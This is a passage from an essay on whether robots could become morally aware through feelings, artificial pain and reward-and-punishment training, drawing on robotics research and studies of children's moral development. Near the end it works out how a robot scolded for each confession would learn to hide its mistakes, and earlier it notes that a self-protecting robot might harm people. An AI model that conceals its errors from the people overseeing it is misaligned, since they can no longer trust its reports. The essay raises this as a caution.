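Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps a living body's temperature and chemistry within survivable limits. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) describe feelings as the mental expression of how well this regulation is going. An ordinary robot has little use for feelings, because people keep it charged and repaired. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their alternative, a robot made of soft materials full of sensors. A cut in its skin could threaten the parts inside, so the robot would have to notice the damage and deal with it.

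Chella (2023), in *Artificial consciousness*, a short review of research on conscious and ethical machines, connects the idea to reinforcement learning. A change that takes the body away from its stable state might go with a negative feeling, and a change back towards that state with a positive one. A simple version of the reward would be

reward = distance from the ideal state before the action − distance after it

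Suppose a motor works best at 40°C and has heated up to 55°C. If the robot rests and the motor cools to 45°C, its distance from the ideal temperature falls from 15 degrees to 5, and the reward is +10. If the robot keeps working and the motor reaches 60°C, the reward is −5. Man and Damasio hope that such a robot would discover its basic values instead of receiving them from a designer. Sripada's objection still applies in part, because somebody has to choose the 40°C, whereas evolution set the temperature of the human body.

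None of this gives the robot a reason to leave the cake. A scolding doesn't heat the motor, so the robot would ignore it unless scoldings predicted something that did affect its body, such as a caregiver withholding the charger. The child's disappointment doesn't heat the motor either. Man and Damasio therefore propose two rules, "feel good" and "feel empathy", the second of which requires a compulsory link between the robot's feelings and other people's. In reward terms, the link might be

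total reward = robot's own reward + k × change in the child's well-being

If losing the cake takes 6 points from the child and k is 0.5, the robot loses 3. With the manufacturer's reward of 5 for a cleared plate, the robot still gains 2 points by clearing it. It would leave the cake only if k were above about 0.83. The robot's concern for the child comes entirely from k, and having a vulnerable body does not set k. A robot that protected its body might even harm people to do so, though Man and Damasio think empathy would prevent this.

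They are also cautious about whether the robot would feel anything. In a passage quoted by Nerdist, they write that homeostatic robots might behave better by acting as if they had feelings, even if they never had full inner experience. A robot that only acts as if it feels would satisfy the behavioural view, but it is what Véliz calls a moral zombie.

### From artificial pain to empathy

The roboticist Minoru Asada has tried to work out how the missing link could develop. Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, sets out a programme in five steps:

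1. Engineers give the robot a nervous system for pain.
2. The robot develops a mirror system, which maps the pain it sees in others onto its own.
3. Emotional contagion develops, followed by empathy and compassion.
4. A proto-morality emerges.
5. The robot becomes a moral being, and people owe it moral consideration in return.

The third step depends on the robot learning to distinguish itself from others. Until it can, another's pain simply spreads to it, which is emotional contagion. Emotional empathy requires self-awareness, because the robot must share the pain while recognizing it as someone else's. The robot also stores each painful experience with its cause. When it sees someone in a similar situation, it recalls the experience and uses it to choose an action to reduce the other's pain. A robot that had once trapped its finger in a drawer could open the drawer for a child who had done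 the same, but it would have no such memory to use if the child had lost a cake.

Engineers have built parts of the first step. Asada's group developed a sensor that distinguishes a soft touch from a hard one and connected it to Affetto, a robot made to look like a child's head, which winces when the pressure passes a threshold. But Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* described robots that feel pain as still far off. For the second step, Asada cites earlier models of how a robot could come to match people's movements with its own and their facial expressions with its internal states. Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada gives no empirical evidence that a robot with such a nervous system would feel pain or become aware of others' suffering. The later steps build on these two, so they are conjecture as well.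 In *Artificial Pain*, a workshop paper on the same programme, Asada calls the whole scheme a working hypothesis. *Toward Socially Aware Robots* (Asada and Kawai, 2026) continues the work and adds questions of governance.

*Evolving Robot Empathy through the Generation of Artificial Pain* (Anshar, 2017) shows what the first two steps can look like as behaviour. The experiment assigned artificial pain to certain regions of a joint's range in NAO humanoid robots. The robot predicted its own joint movements and could warn a person that a task was going to cause it artificial pain, which resembles anticipating punishment. If the warning failed, the robot adjusted the joint's stiffness to protect itself.

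In a further experiment, one robot watched another and reacted when it detected artificial pain in the other's movements. This required the two robots to have similar shoulders. Anshar hopes to use the method in robots that help with shoulder therapy, where the robot's joint and the patient's might be similar enough. But no joint in the robot corresponds to a feeling such as looking forward to a piece of cake. Anshar also uses "pain" as the name for a region of joint positions. If the program called that region "fault" instead, the robot would give the same warnings and the observer would react the same way.

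### Whether a pain signal hurts

A robot can also learn to anticipate artificial pain. *Could a robot feel pain?* (Sharkey, 2024) describes a NAO robot whose arm was hit by a black object. Its network linked the sight of the object to a "pain" module, and when the object came back, the robot moved its arm away. Sharkey thinks such robots show at most a version of nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli and the reflexes that follow. In people, nociception and pain can each occur without the other. Soldiers may not notice a wound during a battle, and people who have lost a limb may feel pain where it used to be.

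Biologists who study pain in animals look for more than a reflex. In one set of experiments, Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon injected trout with bee venom, vinegar or harmless salt water, and handled a fourth group without injecting it. The trout given venom or vinegar behaved as if distressed until they received morphine. Other signs of pain include guarding a wound, avoiding places where something painful happened, weighing pain against other goals and learning to take painkillers. Some scientists still dispute that fish feel pain.

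The cake robot would pass several of these tests. It avoids the plate that led to scoldings, and it trades a scolding off against the reward for tidiness. If it had a button that silenced the caregiver, it would learn to press it, much as an animal learns to give itself a painkiller. The robot needs only a few stored numbers to do all this. The same behaviour is better evidence of feeling in animals, because they have nervous systems that resemble ours and nobody designed them to behave that way. Sharkey therefore asks for neurological evidence as well as behaviour, and finds that robots meet few of the criteria. Sharkey also doubts that robots will ever meet them, because a living body continually makes and maintains its own parts, while a robot's parts come from outside and people can replace them without disturbing the rest.

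The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum take nearly the opposite position. Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, define a "conscious Turing machine", a mathematical model based on the global workspace theory of the neuroscientist Bernard Baars. Baars compares consciousness to a stage watched by a large audience of unconscious specialists. In the Blums' machine, every processor in the audience submits a message at every tick of a clock:

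message = (address, time, content, weight, intensity, mood)

The content might be the pain of a torn ligament. The sign of the weight shows whether the processor rates the content as good or bad, and its size shows how important the processor estimates it is to broadcast the message. The messages compete, and the machine broadcasts the winner to all the processors. The Blums define conscious awareness as receiving this broadcast. A severe pain would presumably keep winning and crowd out most other things, as it does in people.

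The Blums ask whether the machine can experience pain or only simulate it. They argue that even a complete knowledge of the brain's circuits would not explain why pain hurts. They explain pain by how the machine's processors predict, compete and learn, and by the rich inner language the processors share. They mean this explanation to apply to silicon machines as well as living things, so if they are right, a robot needs no living body to feel pain. But they distinguish their definition of awareness from the feeling of awareness. A sceptic could agree that every processor received the message about the ligament and still deny that the machine felt pain.

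Much of the research Chella reviews has the same gap. One example is a simulated car controlled by ARCADIA, a program with a mechanism for focusing attention. In one scenario, the car's attention is on the road when it hits a pedestrian who walks into its path. In another, its attention is on the pedestrian, and it steers to bring the pedestrian into the centre of its path. The researchers hold ARCADIA responsible only in the second case, because only then did it commit all its resources to the pedestrian. That is a plausible account of deliberate action, but the car could satisfy it without feeling anything. Chella suggests that a machine with some form of artificial consciousness could in principle be a moral agent, but leaves open whether ethical behaviour requires such consciousness.

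Researchers have since disagreed about how much the body matters. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, think present AI cannot reproduce human consciousness, but do not rule out a very different form of it. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, argues that if moral status depends on experience, a conscious program without a body would have the same claim to consideration as a conscious robot. A body would still affect how people treat the machine, because they respond to its gaze, closeness and touch. Küçükuncular therefore asks for unusually strong evidence before anyone declares a machine conscious. By Smids's argument against Danaher, a whimper that a manufacturer built in would not be strong evidence.

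### Moral tasks that may not need feeling

Even if no robot can feel, robots may still be able to do some things that call for moral awareness. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, ask which moral decisions depend on consciousness. They count any choice influenced by its effects on others as a moral choice, which includes the cake example. A robot without consciousness can handle many such choices by applying rules to the available facts. Harder cases require it to recognise that a situation is morally significant, search for missing information and judge what other people intend, all in time to act.

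Wallach and colleagues think that consciousness helps with these harder cases, but mostly in a functional sense. They use LIDA, another model based on Baars's theory, to explain how. In LIDA, small programs search the current situation for particular features, and thousands of these programs could look for morally relevant features. Programs that find related information form groups that compete for attention, and the winning group's information is broadcast to the whole system. This happens about five to ten times a second. In the kitchen, "clear the plate" might win first, and an objection such as "someone is saving that cake" might win in a later cycle. The exchange continues until no objection is left or time runs out. Objections fade with each cycle unless strong links to something like shame or fear keep them active.

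LIDA represents shame as a negative association, and Wallach and colleagues admit that this may not capture what shame is like. They also note that nobody had fully built LIDA or any comparable system. But their analysis helps show more exactly where feeling matters. Noticing that a child has saved some cake seems to require attention and knowledge, and a robot could have both without feeling anything. If the cake is in the bin and the child is crying, the robot might work out that a hug or an apology would help. Wallach and colleagues call this "deductive empathy", and think it may be all that a silicon machine can achieve if only living things can feel. The robot could comfort the child effectively, but if it said "I know how you feel", that would be false.

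The view that moral awareness requires feeling is therefore strongest for concern, which requires feeling by definition, and weakest for noticing. Véliz disagrees with Baum and colleagues about whether acting for moral reasons requires feeling.

### If the punishment is felt

If engineers built a robot that scolding could hurt, using punishment to teach it morality might wrong it. But a robot that feels nothing lacks what the feeling view requires for moral awareness. Asada's fifth step already implies that the training could wrong the robot, since a robot that became a moral being would also have a claim on its makers.

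A manufacturer that made a robot able to feel guilt would be creating a capacity to suffer in order to get a better product. Parents also sometimes make their children feel guilty, and few people think this alone wrongs them, but a child can already suffer and needs a moral education for its own good. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Sharkey cites, sees no reason to make a robot suffer, even to help it report damage or ill treatment.

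Even if a robot could feel punishment, that would not by itself make it care about others. A robot that dreaded scoldings would be sentient, but its distress would be about itself. Véliz's argument requires that a moral agent know what pleasure and pain are like, but not that its teachers hurt it whenever it makes a mistake. This weakens the connection between the two halves of the dilemma, because a sentient robot might learn to care without painful punishment.

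One possibility is to teach only by reward, which is easy to arrange mathematically. In the cake example, clearing the plate brings 5 and then −10, while leaving it brings 0 and then 0. If the teacher adds 10 to every number, clearing brings 15 and then 0, and leaving brings 10 and then 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 15 and 19. Leaving the cake is still better by 4, so the robot would learn the same behaviour without ever receiving a negative number.

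It is unclear whether the robot would suffer less. If bad feelings came from negative rewards, this change would remove them. If they came from negative prediction errors, it might change very little, because a robot that expected 19 and got 15 would still have a prediction error of −4. Balkenius and colleagues define frustration in much this way. Nobody knows which quantity in a robot, if any, would correspond to how it feels, so a caregiver can't be sure that avoiding negative rewards would make training painless.

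Another possibility is to teach through empathy. The robot would share the child's disappointment at losing the cake and would leave the next piece alone to spare the child. This comes closer to concern than a scolding does, because the robot's distress is about the child. But the robot would still be distressed, and in an unhappy household it could be distressed often. Chella mentions a different approach, which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the researchers Agarwal and Edelman have discussed. A machine might be conscious but suffer little if its experiences were similar to the meditative states of the Buddhist tradition. If the same calm left the machine unmoved by a crying child, however, it would raise a new difficulty for the view that moral awareness requires feeling.

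Chella reports that Metzinger has also proposed a moratorium on work towards artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. The proposal is attractive because a company can copy one trained robot's software into thousands of others, along with whatever suffering it involves. If Sharkey is right about sentience, a moratorium would prevent little or no suffering. If the Blums are right, it might prevent a lot, but it would also delay the only robots that the feeling view could count as morally aware.

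A moratorium on deliberate attempts to produce feeling in robots would not help if ordinary training produced it by accident. The philosopher Jeff Sebo proposes multiplying the probability that a being is sentient by the moral weight it would have if it were. Suppose 10,000 household robots each receive 100 scoldings, and there is a 1% chance that such robots feel them. The million scoldings would then count as much as 10,000 that were certainly felt. Sharkey objects that this approach would include far too much, since Sebo extends partial moral status to plants as well as robots. The calculation also depends entirely on the 1%, which nobody has a good way to estimate. But if a gentler teaching method works equally well, even a very small probability that the robots feel is a reason to use it.

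### Breaking a robot's legs

Punishing a robot also affects the people who do it. In *Punishable AI*, Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020) asked 20 people, mostly students, to punish a six-legged, insect-like robot each time it strayed from a marked path it was supposedly learning to follow. They had to scold it first, then dazzle it with a torch and finally break off one of its legs. The robot trembled in response to light and touch. Participants found out only afterwards that it had been walking at random and wasn't learning.

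Video recordings of 19 participants show that all of them scolded and dazzled the robot. Three stopped when they were told to break one of its legs. The other 16 broke at least one, and continued until the robot no longer worked. Many of them laughed nervously, hesitated or looked to the experimenter for guidance. The experimenter urged anyone who hesitated to go on, in a procedure loosely based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, so the results are weak evidence of what people would do at home. Sharkey describes a workshop run by the researcher Kate Darling in which participants refused to "torture and kill" toy robot dinosaurs.

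In the interviews, twelve people expressed sympathy for the robot and seven suspected that it might have feelings. Eleven stressed that it was only an object, sometimes in the same sentence as they expressed sympathy. Participants preferred dazzling to the other punishments, partly because it was less like anything they would do to a person. Ten believed that dazzling had improved the robot's walking, although the robot actually walked at random. A caregiver could similarly come to believe that harsh punishment works when it has no effect.

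Véliz considers punishing a robot that feels nothing to be only a show, and a harmful one if it distracts from the people who built and sold the robot. Küçükuncular's distinction between a robot's moral status and people's treatment of it suggests another reason for care. Designers can foresee that people will react to a robot as if it were conscious, even without credible evidence that it is, and so have duties to those people. Five of the participants worried that punishing robots could affect how people treat one another. Kant had the same worry about cruelty to animals, which he regarded as little more than machines. The worry would also apply to a child who watched a caregiver punish the household robot over a piece of cake, though Rossmy and colleagues did not test whether punishing a robot changes how people treat one another.

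## How far children learn morality from reward and punishment

A caregiver who scolds a robot over a piece of cake is using a method that seems to work on children. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that the right reinforcement could lead people to judge almost anything right or wrong. Most researchers now think that biology and culture both contribute to moral judgement. Children clearly learn a good deal of their morality, since moral rules vary between cultures. Nichols gives the example of the Mbuti, who think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. It is much less clear how much of this learning depends on reward and punishment.

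### Children who could not learn from punishment

In 1999, researchers at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had grown up without acquiring ordinary morality. Both had damage to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. One, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to scolding or physical punishment. She later stole, lied constantly and was dangerously insensitive to her own baby's needs. The other, a man of 23, had lost part of his brain at three months, when surgeons removed a tumour. He stole, threatened people and ran up debts. Neither expressed guilt. Both came from stable homes with attentive parents, and their siblings had turned out well.

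Their intelligence was normal, so the researchers tested how they made decisions. In one task, players draw cards from several decks, some of which pay well at first but lose more in the long run. Healthy players learn to avoid these decks. They also begin to sweat slightly before choosing a risky card, which electrodes on the skin can detect. The two patients kept choosing the bad decks and did not show this response beforehand, although their skin responded normally to a sudden loud noise. Apparently they could react to something unpleasant when it happened but did not anticipate punishment.

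People who suffer similar damage as adults also prefer the bad decks and lack the advance reaction, but they can usually still say what would be right when given a moral problem. The two patients injured in infancy could not do this. They reasoned about Kohlberg's dilemmas at a level typical of ten-year-olds, mainly considering how to avoid punishment, even though punishment had done little to change their own behaviour. The comparison suggests that people need to anticipate punishment to acquire moral knowledge, but not to keep it. This is probably the best evidence about children for the developmental view.

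These are still only two cases, and the injuries may have affected more than learning from punishment. Both patients showed little empathy, and years of instruction at home and school had also failed. A general emotional impairment could explain all of this.

Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex in the first years of life*, studied all seven suitable patients on the Iowa register who were injured before about age five. Five had severe social difficulties despite generally normal intelligence. A sixth had social difficulties along with broader impairments, and the seventh, a nine-year-old girl, had developed almost normally. None of seven comparison patients with damage elsewhere in the brain had severe social difficulties. But the psychologist who rated the patients' behaviour knew the purpose of the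 study. Two of the seven prefrontal patients closely match the 1999 patients in the cause and timing of their injuries, so this is probably not an independent replication.

A later Iowa study presented 50 imaginary choices to people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the same region. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) reports that the earlier the damage, the more willing they were to approve of selfish acts such as harming an annoying boss. Those injured before age five approved most often, while those injured as adults answered much like healthy people. But the patients injured early gave normal answers about whether to lie to save others from harm. The researchers conclude that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but have trouble weighing it against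 their own interests.

The researchers suggest that this part of the brain lets children learn from experience that selfish acts are unpleasant. Their example is a child who grabs a toy and gets a reaction from the other child, and perhaps from a parent or teacher. The brain studies can't show which of these reactions the child learns from.

### Traces of punishment in adult judgement

If punishment teaches children morality, adults' moral judgements may still show signs of it. Cushman (2013) finds such signs in the trolley problem. Most people would divert the trolley towards one person to save five, but would not push someone into its path. Cushman suggests that a model-free process has stored a negative value for pushing people, because pushing usually leads to a crying victim or a reprimand, while flipping a switch has no such history. The theory could also explain why people judge killing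 more harshly than letting someone die. Model-free learning mainly attaches values to actions, so people have a weaker learned aversion to doing nothing.

In one experiment that Cushman describes, volunteers pretended to do harm, for example by firing a fake gun at the experimenter or smacking a baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, and narrowed more than when they watched someone else do the same things. Nobody expected harm to result, so the aversion seems to be to the act itself. In other studies, researchers asked people how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife. Those who disliked the idea more were also more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save five, even when two years separated the two sets of questions.

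Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, gives a similar account but adds that parents tell children not to hurt people and warn them what will happen if they do. Imagining those consequences can train a child's model-free system much as experiencing them would. On this account, a child could come to dislike the thought of hitting someone without ever having done it.

Crockett also thinks that people's aversion to harm comes partly from a fixed reflex to hold back when they expect something bad. When people think through a plan, this reflex may make them give less weight to everything that follows the first bad event. Suppose saving five people counts as +5 and killing one as −1, and the reflex halves the weight of the death and of anything that depends on it. If the death is a side effect, the plan is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If the death is the means of saving the five, the rescue depends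 on it, and the plan is worth only 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. This could explain why people object more to harming someone as a means than as a side effect, even if they have never been punished for it.

Ayars (2016) objects in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* that finding an act unpleasant is different from judging it wrong. Suppose Sam goes to the same coffee shop every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam may never want to enter a café again, but he won't think other people are wrong to do so. Similarly, the volunteers who hated smacking the doll presumably did not think they were doing anything wrong. Ayars suggests that people may also need to recognise that an act breaks a rule before judging it wrong. An aversion learned from punishment could then make the rule feel more serious without being its source.

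The theory also predicts that people with different histories of punishment will make different judgements, and Ayars finds little evidence that they do. About 90% of people condemn pushing the man, and so do children as young as three. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, so on Cushman's account they should have learned a stronger aversion to pushing. But in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person for five in such cases. Cushman could reply that a few playground incidents are enough to teach almost everyone the same aversion. If so, the theory would be hard to test by comparing groups.

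One way around this is to train people directly. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, asked 130 adults which of two equally large groups of hostages to save. Each group was shown as a die, with the hostages inside the spots. For some participants the "correct" choice was always the die with fewer spots, and for others it was the die with more. After 30 rounds with feedback, participants kept applying the rule in 20 rounds without it. In a second experiment, the groups differed in size during the final rounds, and participants preferred to save more people when this conflicted with the rule. Feedback can therefore change moral choices, at least when nothing else distinguishes the options. But the participants may only have learned what the experimenters wanted, and they already had moral views that the feedback did not override.

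### Concern in the first two years

Children may also have some of the capacities that morality draws on before anyone disciplines them. In a 1971 experiment that Nichols describes, newborns cried more when they heard a recording of another newborn's cry than an older baby's cry, a computer-generated cry or equally loud white noise. Two other teams replicated the result. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reports that babies can also tell recordings of their own crying from another infant's, so they are probably not mistaking the other baby's cry for their own. Even so, a newborn that cries along may be upset without feeling concern for the other baby.

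Researchers disagree about when distress turns into concern. *Caring babies* (Davidov, Paz and colleagues, 2021) followed 165 Israeli infants from 3 to 18 months of age. The infants watched their mother and an experimenter pretend to be hurt, and saw a video of a crying baby. Some showed concern at 3 months, for instance by looking sober or frowning at the person in distress. Those who showed more concern early on were more likely to try to help or comfort someone at 18 months.

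Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, doubted that such slight changes of expression showed concern, because a frown can also mean surprise. They tested 127 infants between 6 and 18 months and added an adult who laughed as a comparison. In the first year, the infants' reactions to laughter and pain differed only slightly and inconsistently. Clear differences appeared in the second year. At six months, the infants who seemed most concerned also tended to be the most distressed, which suggests that they had caught the adult's emotion but were not yet concerned for the adult.

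The laughing adult makes this the more demanding test, so the second year is the safer estimate. However, *Early empathy development* (Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues, 2025) found concerned expressions and the first attempts at comforting at nine months, in Ugandan villages and around the English city of York. The study compared these responses with those to an adult who had the same accident but stayed calm. In observations outside experiments, reported in *The typical and atypical development of empathy*, most children under three seemed indifferent when a classmate cried.

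If concern starts later, children have more time to learn it, though not necessarily by punishment. Paulus and colleagues found that concern in the second year was related to how sensitively mothers responded to their children's signals. Parents may encourage concern by showing it. But a victim's tears can discourage hitting only if the child who hits already minds them. The cake robot's designer would have to supply this concern through a reward that depends on how the child in that example is doing.

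### Hitting and wearing pyjamas

Adults punish children both for hitting and for breaking local rules, such as by wearing pyjamas to school, but children begin to distinguish the two very early. If they learned right and wrong only from punishment, they should regard both as the same kind of offence, differing at most in seriousness. In 1981, the psychologist Judith Smetana interviewed 44 preschool children between about two and a half and nearly five. They tended to say that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it, but that not sitting on the rug at story time would be all right if there were no rule. *Cultivating conscience* also reports that children of three and four consistently judge hitting another child to be wrong in different settings.

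Researchers have repeatedly found this moral/conventional distinction but dispute how sharp it is. Daniel Kelly and colleagues reported in 2007 that adults were more accepting of some harmful acts, such as whipping a sailor, if authorities had allowed them or they had happened long ago. Playground examples may therefore make the distinction look sharper than it is.

A supporter of reward learning can reply that the two offences have different consequences. Hitting leads to a scolding and a crying victim, while wearing pyjamas leads only to a scolding. Cushman describes a theory by James Blair that witnessing a victim's distress is unpleasant, so most children learn to avoid causing it. A robot could learn the same difference if it received −10 for a scolding and another −10 for tears. It would continue to avoid hitting in a school where nobody scolded it, because the tears would still follow,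 but it would have learned this from the victim rather than the teacher. The robot would still have only a lower number for hitting, whereas Smetana's children judged what would be wrong if the rules changed.

Children can also learn the difference from what people tell them. Nichols considers the ability to learn from testimony a critical part of moral learning, along with the ability to infer from examples how widely a rule applies. A father who explains that hitting hurts, and that people just don't wear pyjamas to school, can teach both rules and the difference between them without punishing anyone.

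### Forbidden toys

Experiments on internalisation examine what punishment does to a child who already knows the rule, which the evidence above does not show. They remove the threat or the reward and observe what children do next.

Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith published one of the earliest such experiments in 1963, with 22 children of about four. Each child ranked five toys. The experimenter then forbade the child to play with the second favourite and left the room for ten minutes. On one occasion he made a mild threat, saying he would be annoyed, and on another a severe one, saying he would be very angry, take all his toys away and never come back. No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat. For comparison, the experimenter sometimes took the toy with him and made no threat. The children then ranked the toys again.

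| Condition | Liked the toy less | No change | Liked the toy more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Severe threat | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| No threat, toy removed | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Jonathan Freedman tested in 1965 whether the effect would last. He told boys of about seven to ten that it was wrong to play with a battery-powered robot, and threatened some of them with his anger as well. Several weeks later, a different experimenter left the boys with the same toys without forbidding any. Of the boys who had obeyed when threatened with anger, 14 out of 18 now played with the robot, compared with about a third of those who had obeyed when told only that it was wrong. When Freedman had stayed in the room during the first session, so that the boys had no real chance to disobey, the threat of anger made little difference later.

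The usual explanation of Freedman's result is that a severely threatened boy knows why he left the robot alone, while a mildly threatened boy has to find another reason, such as not wanting it much or not being the sort of boy who does such things. Reward learning predicts the opposite result. Suppose a model-free learner gets +5 for playing, −6 for a mild punishment and −20 for a severe one. With a learning rate of 0.5, one punished attempt lowers its estimate for playing from 0 to −0.5 if the punishment is mild, or to −7.5 if it is severe. If the punishments then stop, the mildly punished learner needs one exploratory attempt to start preferring to play, and the severely punished learner needs two. A model-based learner would play in either case once it knew that the threat was gone. If Freedman's result is right, neither kind of learner behaves as the boys did.

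Several teams repeated the basic finding in the 1960s and 1970s. In Mark Lepper's experiment, for instance, children who had resisted a toy under a mild threat cheated less in a different game three weeks later. But these studies were small by modern standards. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a related experiment in which adults wrote essays against their own opinions. Adults who had more freedom to refuse did not shift their opinions further, contrary to the theory that inspired the toy experiments. This result weakens the usual explanation of the findings about children more than the findings themselves, which need a replication on a similar scale.

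### Paid helpers and frightened liars

Rewards can have the same drawback. In a 2008 study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 20-month-old toddlers helped an adult by picking up things the adult couldn't reach. Each time they helped, some received a small toy, some received praise and some received nothing. After the toys and praise stopped, the toddlers who had received toys helped only 53% of the time, compared with 81% for those who had been praised and 89% for those who had received nothing.

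When rewards stop, a reward learner that was already willing to help without them might also help less, but its estimate of the value of helping should fall only to where it started. The rewarded toddlers went on to help less than the unrewarded group. They may have come to see helping as a way to get toys, or they may just have been disappointed for a while. The experimenters did not follow them long enough to tell. A later experiment by Julia Ulber and colleagues found a similar effect on sharing among three-year-olds, which supports the general idea but is not an exact replication.

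Punishment can also teach children to hide what they have done. Victoria Talwar and colleagues (2015) told 372 children aged four to eight not to look at a toy behind them, then left them alone with it. About two-thirds looked, and about two-thirds of those lied about it. Children who expected punishment for looking were less likely to tell the truth. An earlier study by Talwar and Kang Lee compared 84 three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools. Those at the school that used harsh physical punishment lied more often and kept up their lies better. Both studies link punishment to lying, but parents in the earlier study had chosen the schools, so the families may have differed in other ways.

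Reward learning explains this result very well. Suppose confessing always brings −10, while lying brings −10 only when the adult sees through it, say 30% of the time. Lying then brings −3 on average, which is better than confessing. The same calculation would apply to a household robot that could report its own mistakes, and a caregiver who scolded it for every confession would train it to stay silent.

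### Explaining and forcing

Parents usually say something when they punish a child, and what they say may matter more than the punishment. Martin Hoffman distinguished power assertion (force, threats or taking away privileges) from induction (pointing out how an act affects someone else). In 1967, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared reports of parents' discipline with measures of moral development in 444 children aged about 12 or 13. In middle-class families, children whose mothers used more induction tended to show more guilt and consideration, while power assertion was associated with weaker moral development. The pattern was much less clear in working-class families. Hoffman thought that explanation alone would not always work, because a parent may need some pressure to make the child stop and listen.

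Causation could run the other way in a correlation like this, since parents may explain more to children who listen. Ross Parke's 1969 experiment avoids the problem. Boys of about six to eight heard a loud buzzer when they chose certain attractive toys, and then stayed alone with the toys. The buzzer worked better when it sounded as a boy reached for a toy than after he had picked it up, much as the cake robot learns faster from an immediate scolding. But when the experimenter also gave a reason for leaving the toys alone, the boys touched them less, and the timing mattered much less, because the boys knew what the buzzer was about and did not have to work it out from the timing. Other experiments of the period had similar results.

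Grazyna Kochanska found that the same discipline does not suit every child. She followed about a hundred children from toddlerhood to age five and tested whether they would cheat when left alone with a game they could hardly win honestly. Among fearful children, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience. Among fearless children it made little difference, and a secure relationship with the mother mattered more. In later studies of other families, she found parts of this pattern again. The pattern fits the idea that mild anxiety helps a child pay attention to what a parent says, and that a child without such anxiety needs another reason to care what the parent thinks. Minsky's robot would also need such a reason, which a robot that only compares estimates does not have.

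### What to copy from parents

These findings support raising a robot, but not mainly by scolding it. The caregiver should explain whose cake it was and why that matters, and should not punish the robot for admitting that it threw the cake away. It is less clear that mild scolding would work better than severe scolding, because the boys in Freedman's experiment apparently drew conclusions from their own restraint, and the cake robot keeps no record of its restraint. Besides a caregiver who behaves like a parent, the robot would need some of what a child contributes, including a dislike of other people's distress and an ability to use reasons.

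The Iowa patients remain the strongest evidence that punishment is necessary, but similar patients could overturn that conclusion. The 1999 team suggested that teaching with a different balance of reward and punishment might help such children by drawing on other parts of the brain. If a child who could not anticipate punishment learned to judge and act normally after being taught mostly through explanation, then anticipating punishment would be only one way to learn morality, and a robot might not need it. If such teaching failed even in children who clearly minded other people's distress, the case for using punishment to train a robot would be much stronger.

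## Whether learning a community's norms is learning morality

Cultures differ about marriage as well as stealing. According to Nichols, first cousins may marry in Saudi Arabia but never in parts of Korea, and in parts of south India it depends on whether the parents who are siblings are of the same sex. A robot trained by reward and punishment would learn to predict scolding for different marriages in each place.

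A robot that has learned a community's norms through reward and punishment may have learned morality, or it may only have learned to conform, that is, to do what others do and expect because they do and expect it. It could also have learned both, since a community can approve of an act that is right for reasons other than that approval.

### What a norm is, and who gets to teach it

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, count a rule as a norm only if enough people in the community both follow it and demand that others do. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because many people do it but nobody demands it of anyone else.

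On their account, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that people follow and demand it, and tries to follow it for that reason. This is close to a definition of conformity. Conformity and morality largely coincide in queueing, because pushing in is unfair only where others are waiting their turn. They differ in the case of the cake, because throwing it away would wrong the child even in a household where everybody threw away everybody else's food. A robot that left the cake alone only because people demanded it would have no reason to do so in that household.

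A robot trained by reward may not recognise a norm as a norm. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, point out that an ordinary reward function does not separate a community's norms from individual preferences. If a caregiver's scolding counts as −10 whether the robot bins a cake or puts mugs on the wrong shelf, the robot can't tell that the neighbours would object only to the binned cake.

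This matters most when teachers disagree. Suppose a teenager teaches the robot to steal biscuits from guests' bags and rewards it with +5 on 50 occasions. Eighteen other people teach it to share, and each gives it −10 once for stealing. The 68 signals average about +1, so a robot that averages them will steal, while one that counts teachers will find 18 out of 19 against stealing.

Malle and colleagues want a robot to estimate how many people follow a norm and how strongly they demand it. A designer would give the robot a starting estimate of how common the norm is, which it would update by watching people and asking them. Warnings and the severity of sanctions would help it estimate the demand. Malle and Scheutz add in *Learning How to Behave* that nobody could program all human norms in advance, so a robot must keep learning the ones that apply where it works. Counting how many people teach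 each norm protects the robot from one bad teacher, but if 18 people taught it to steal and one taught it to share, it would favour stealing.

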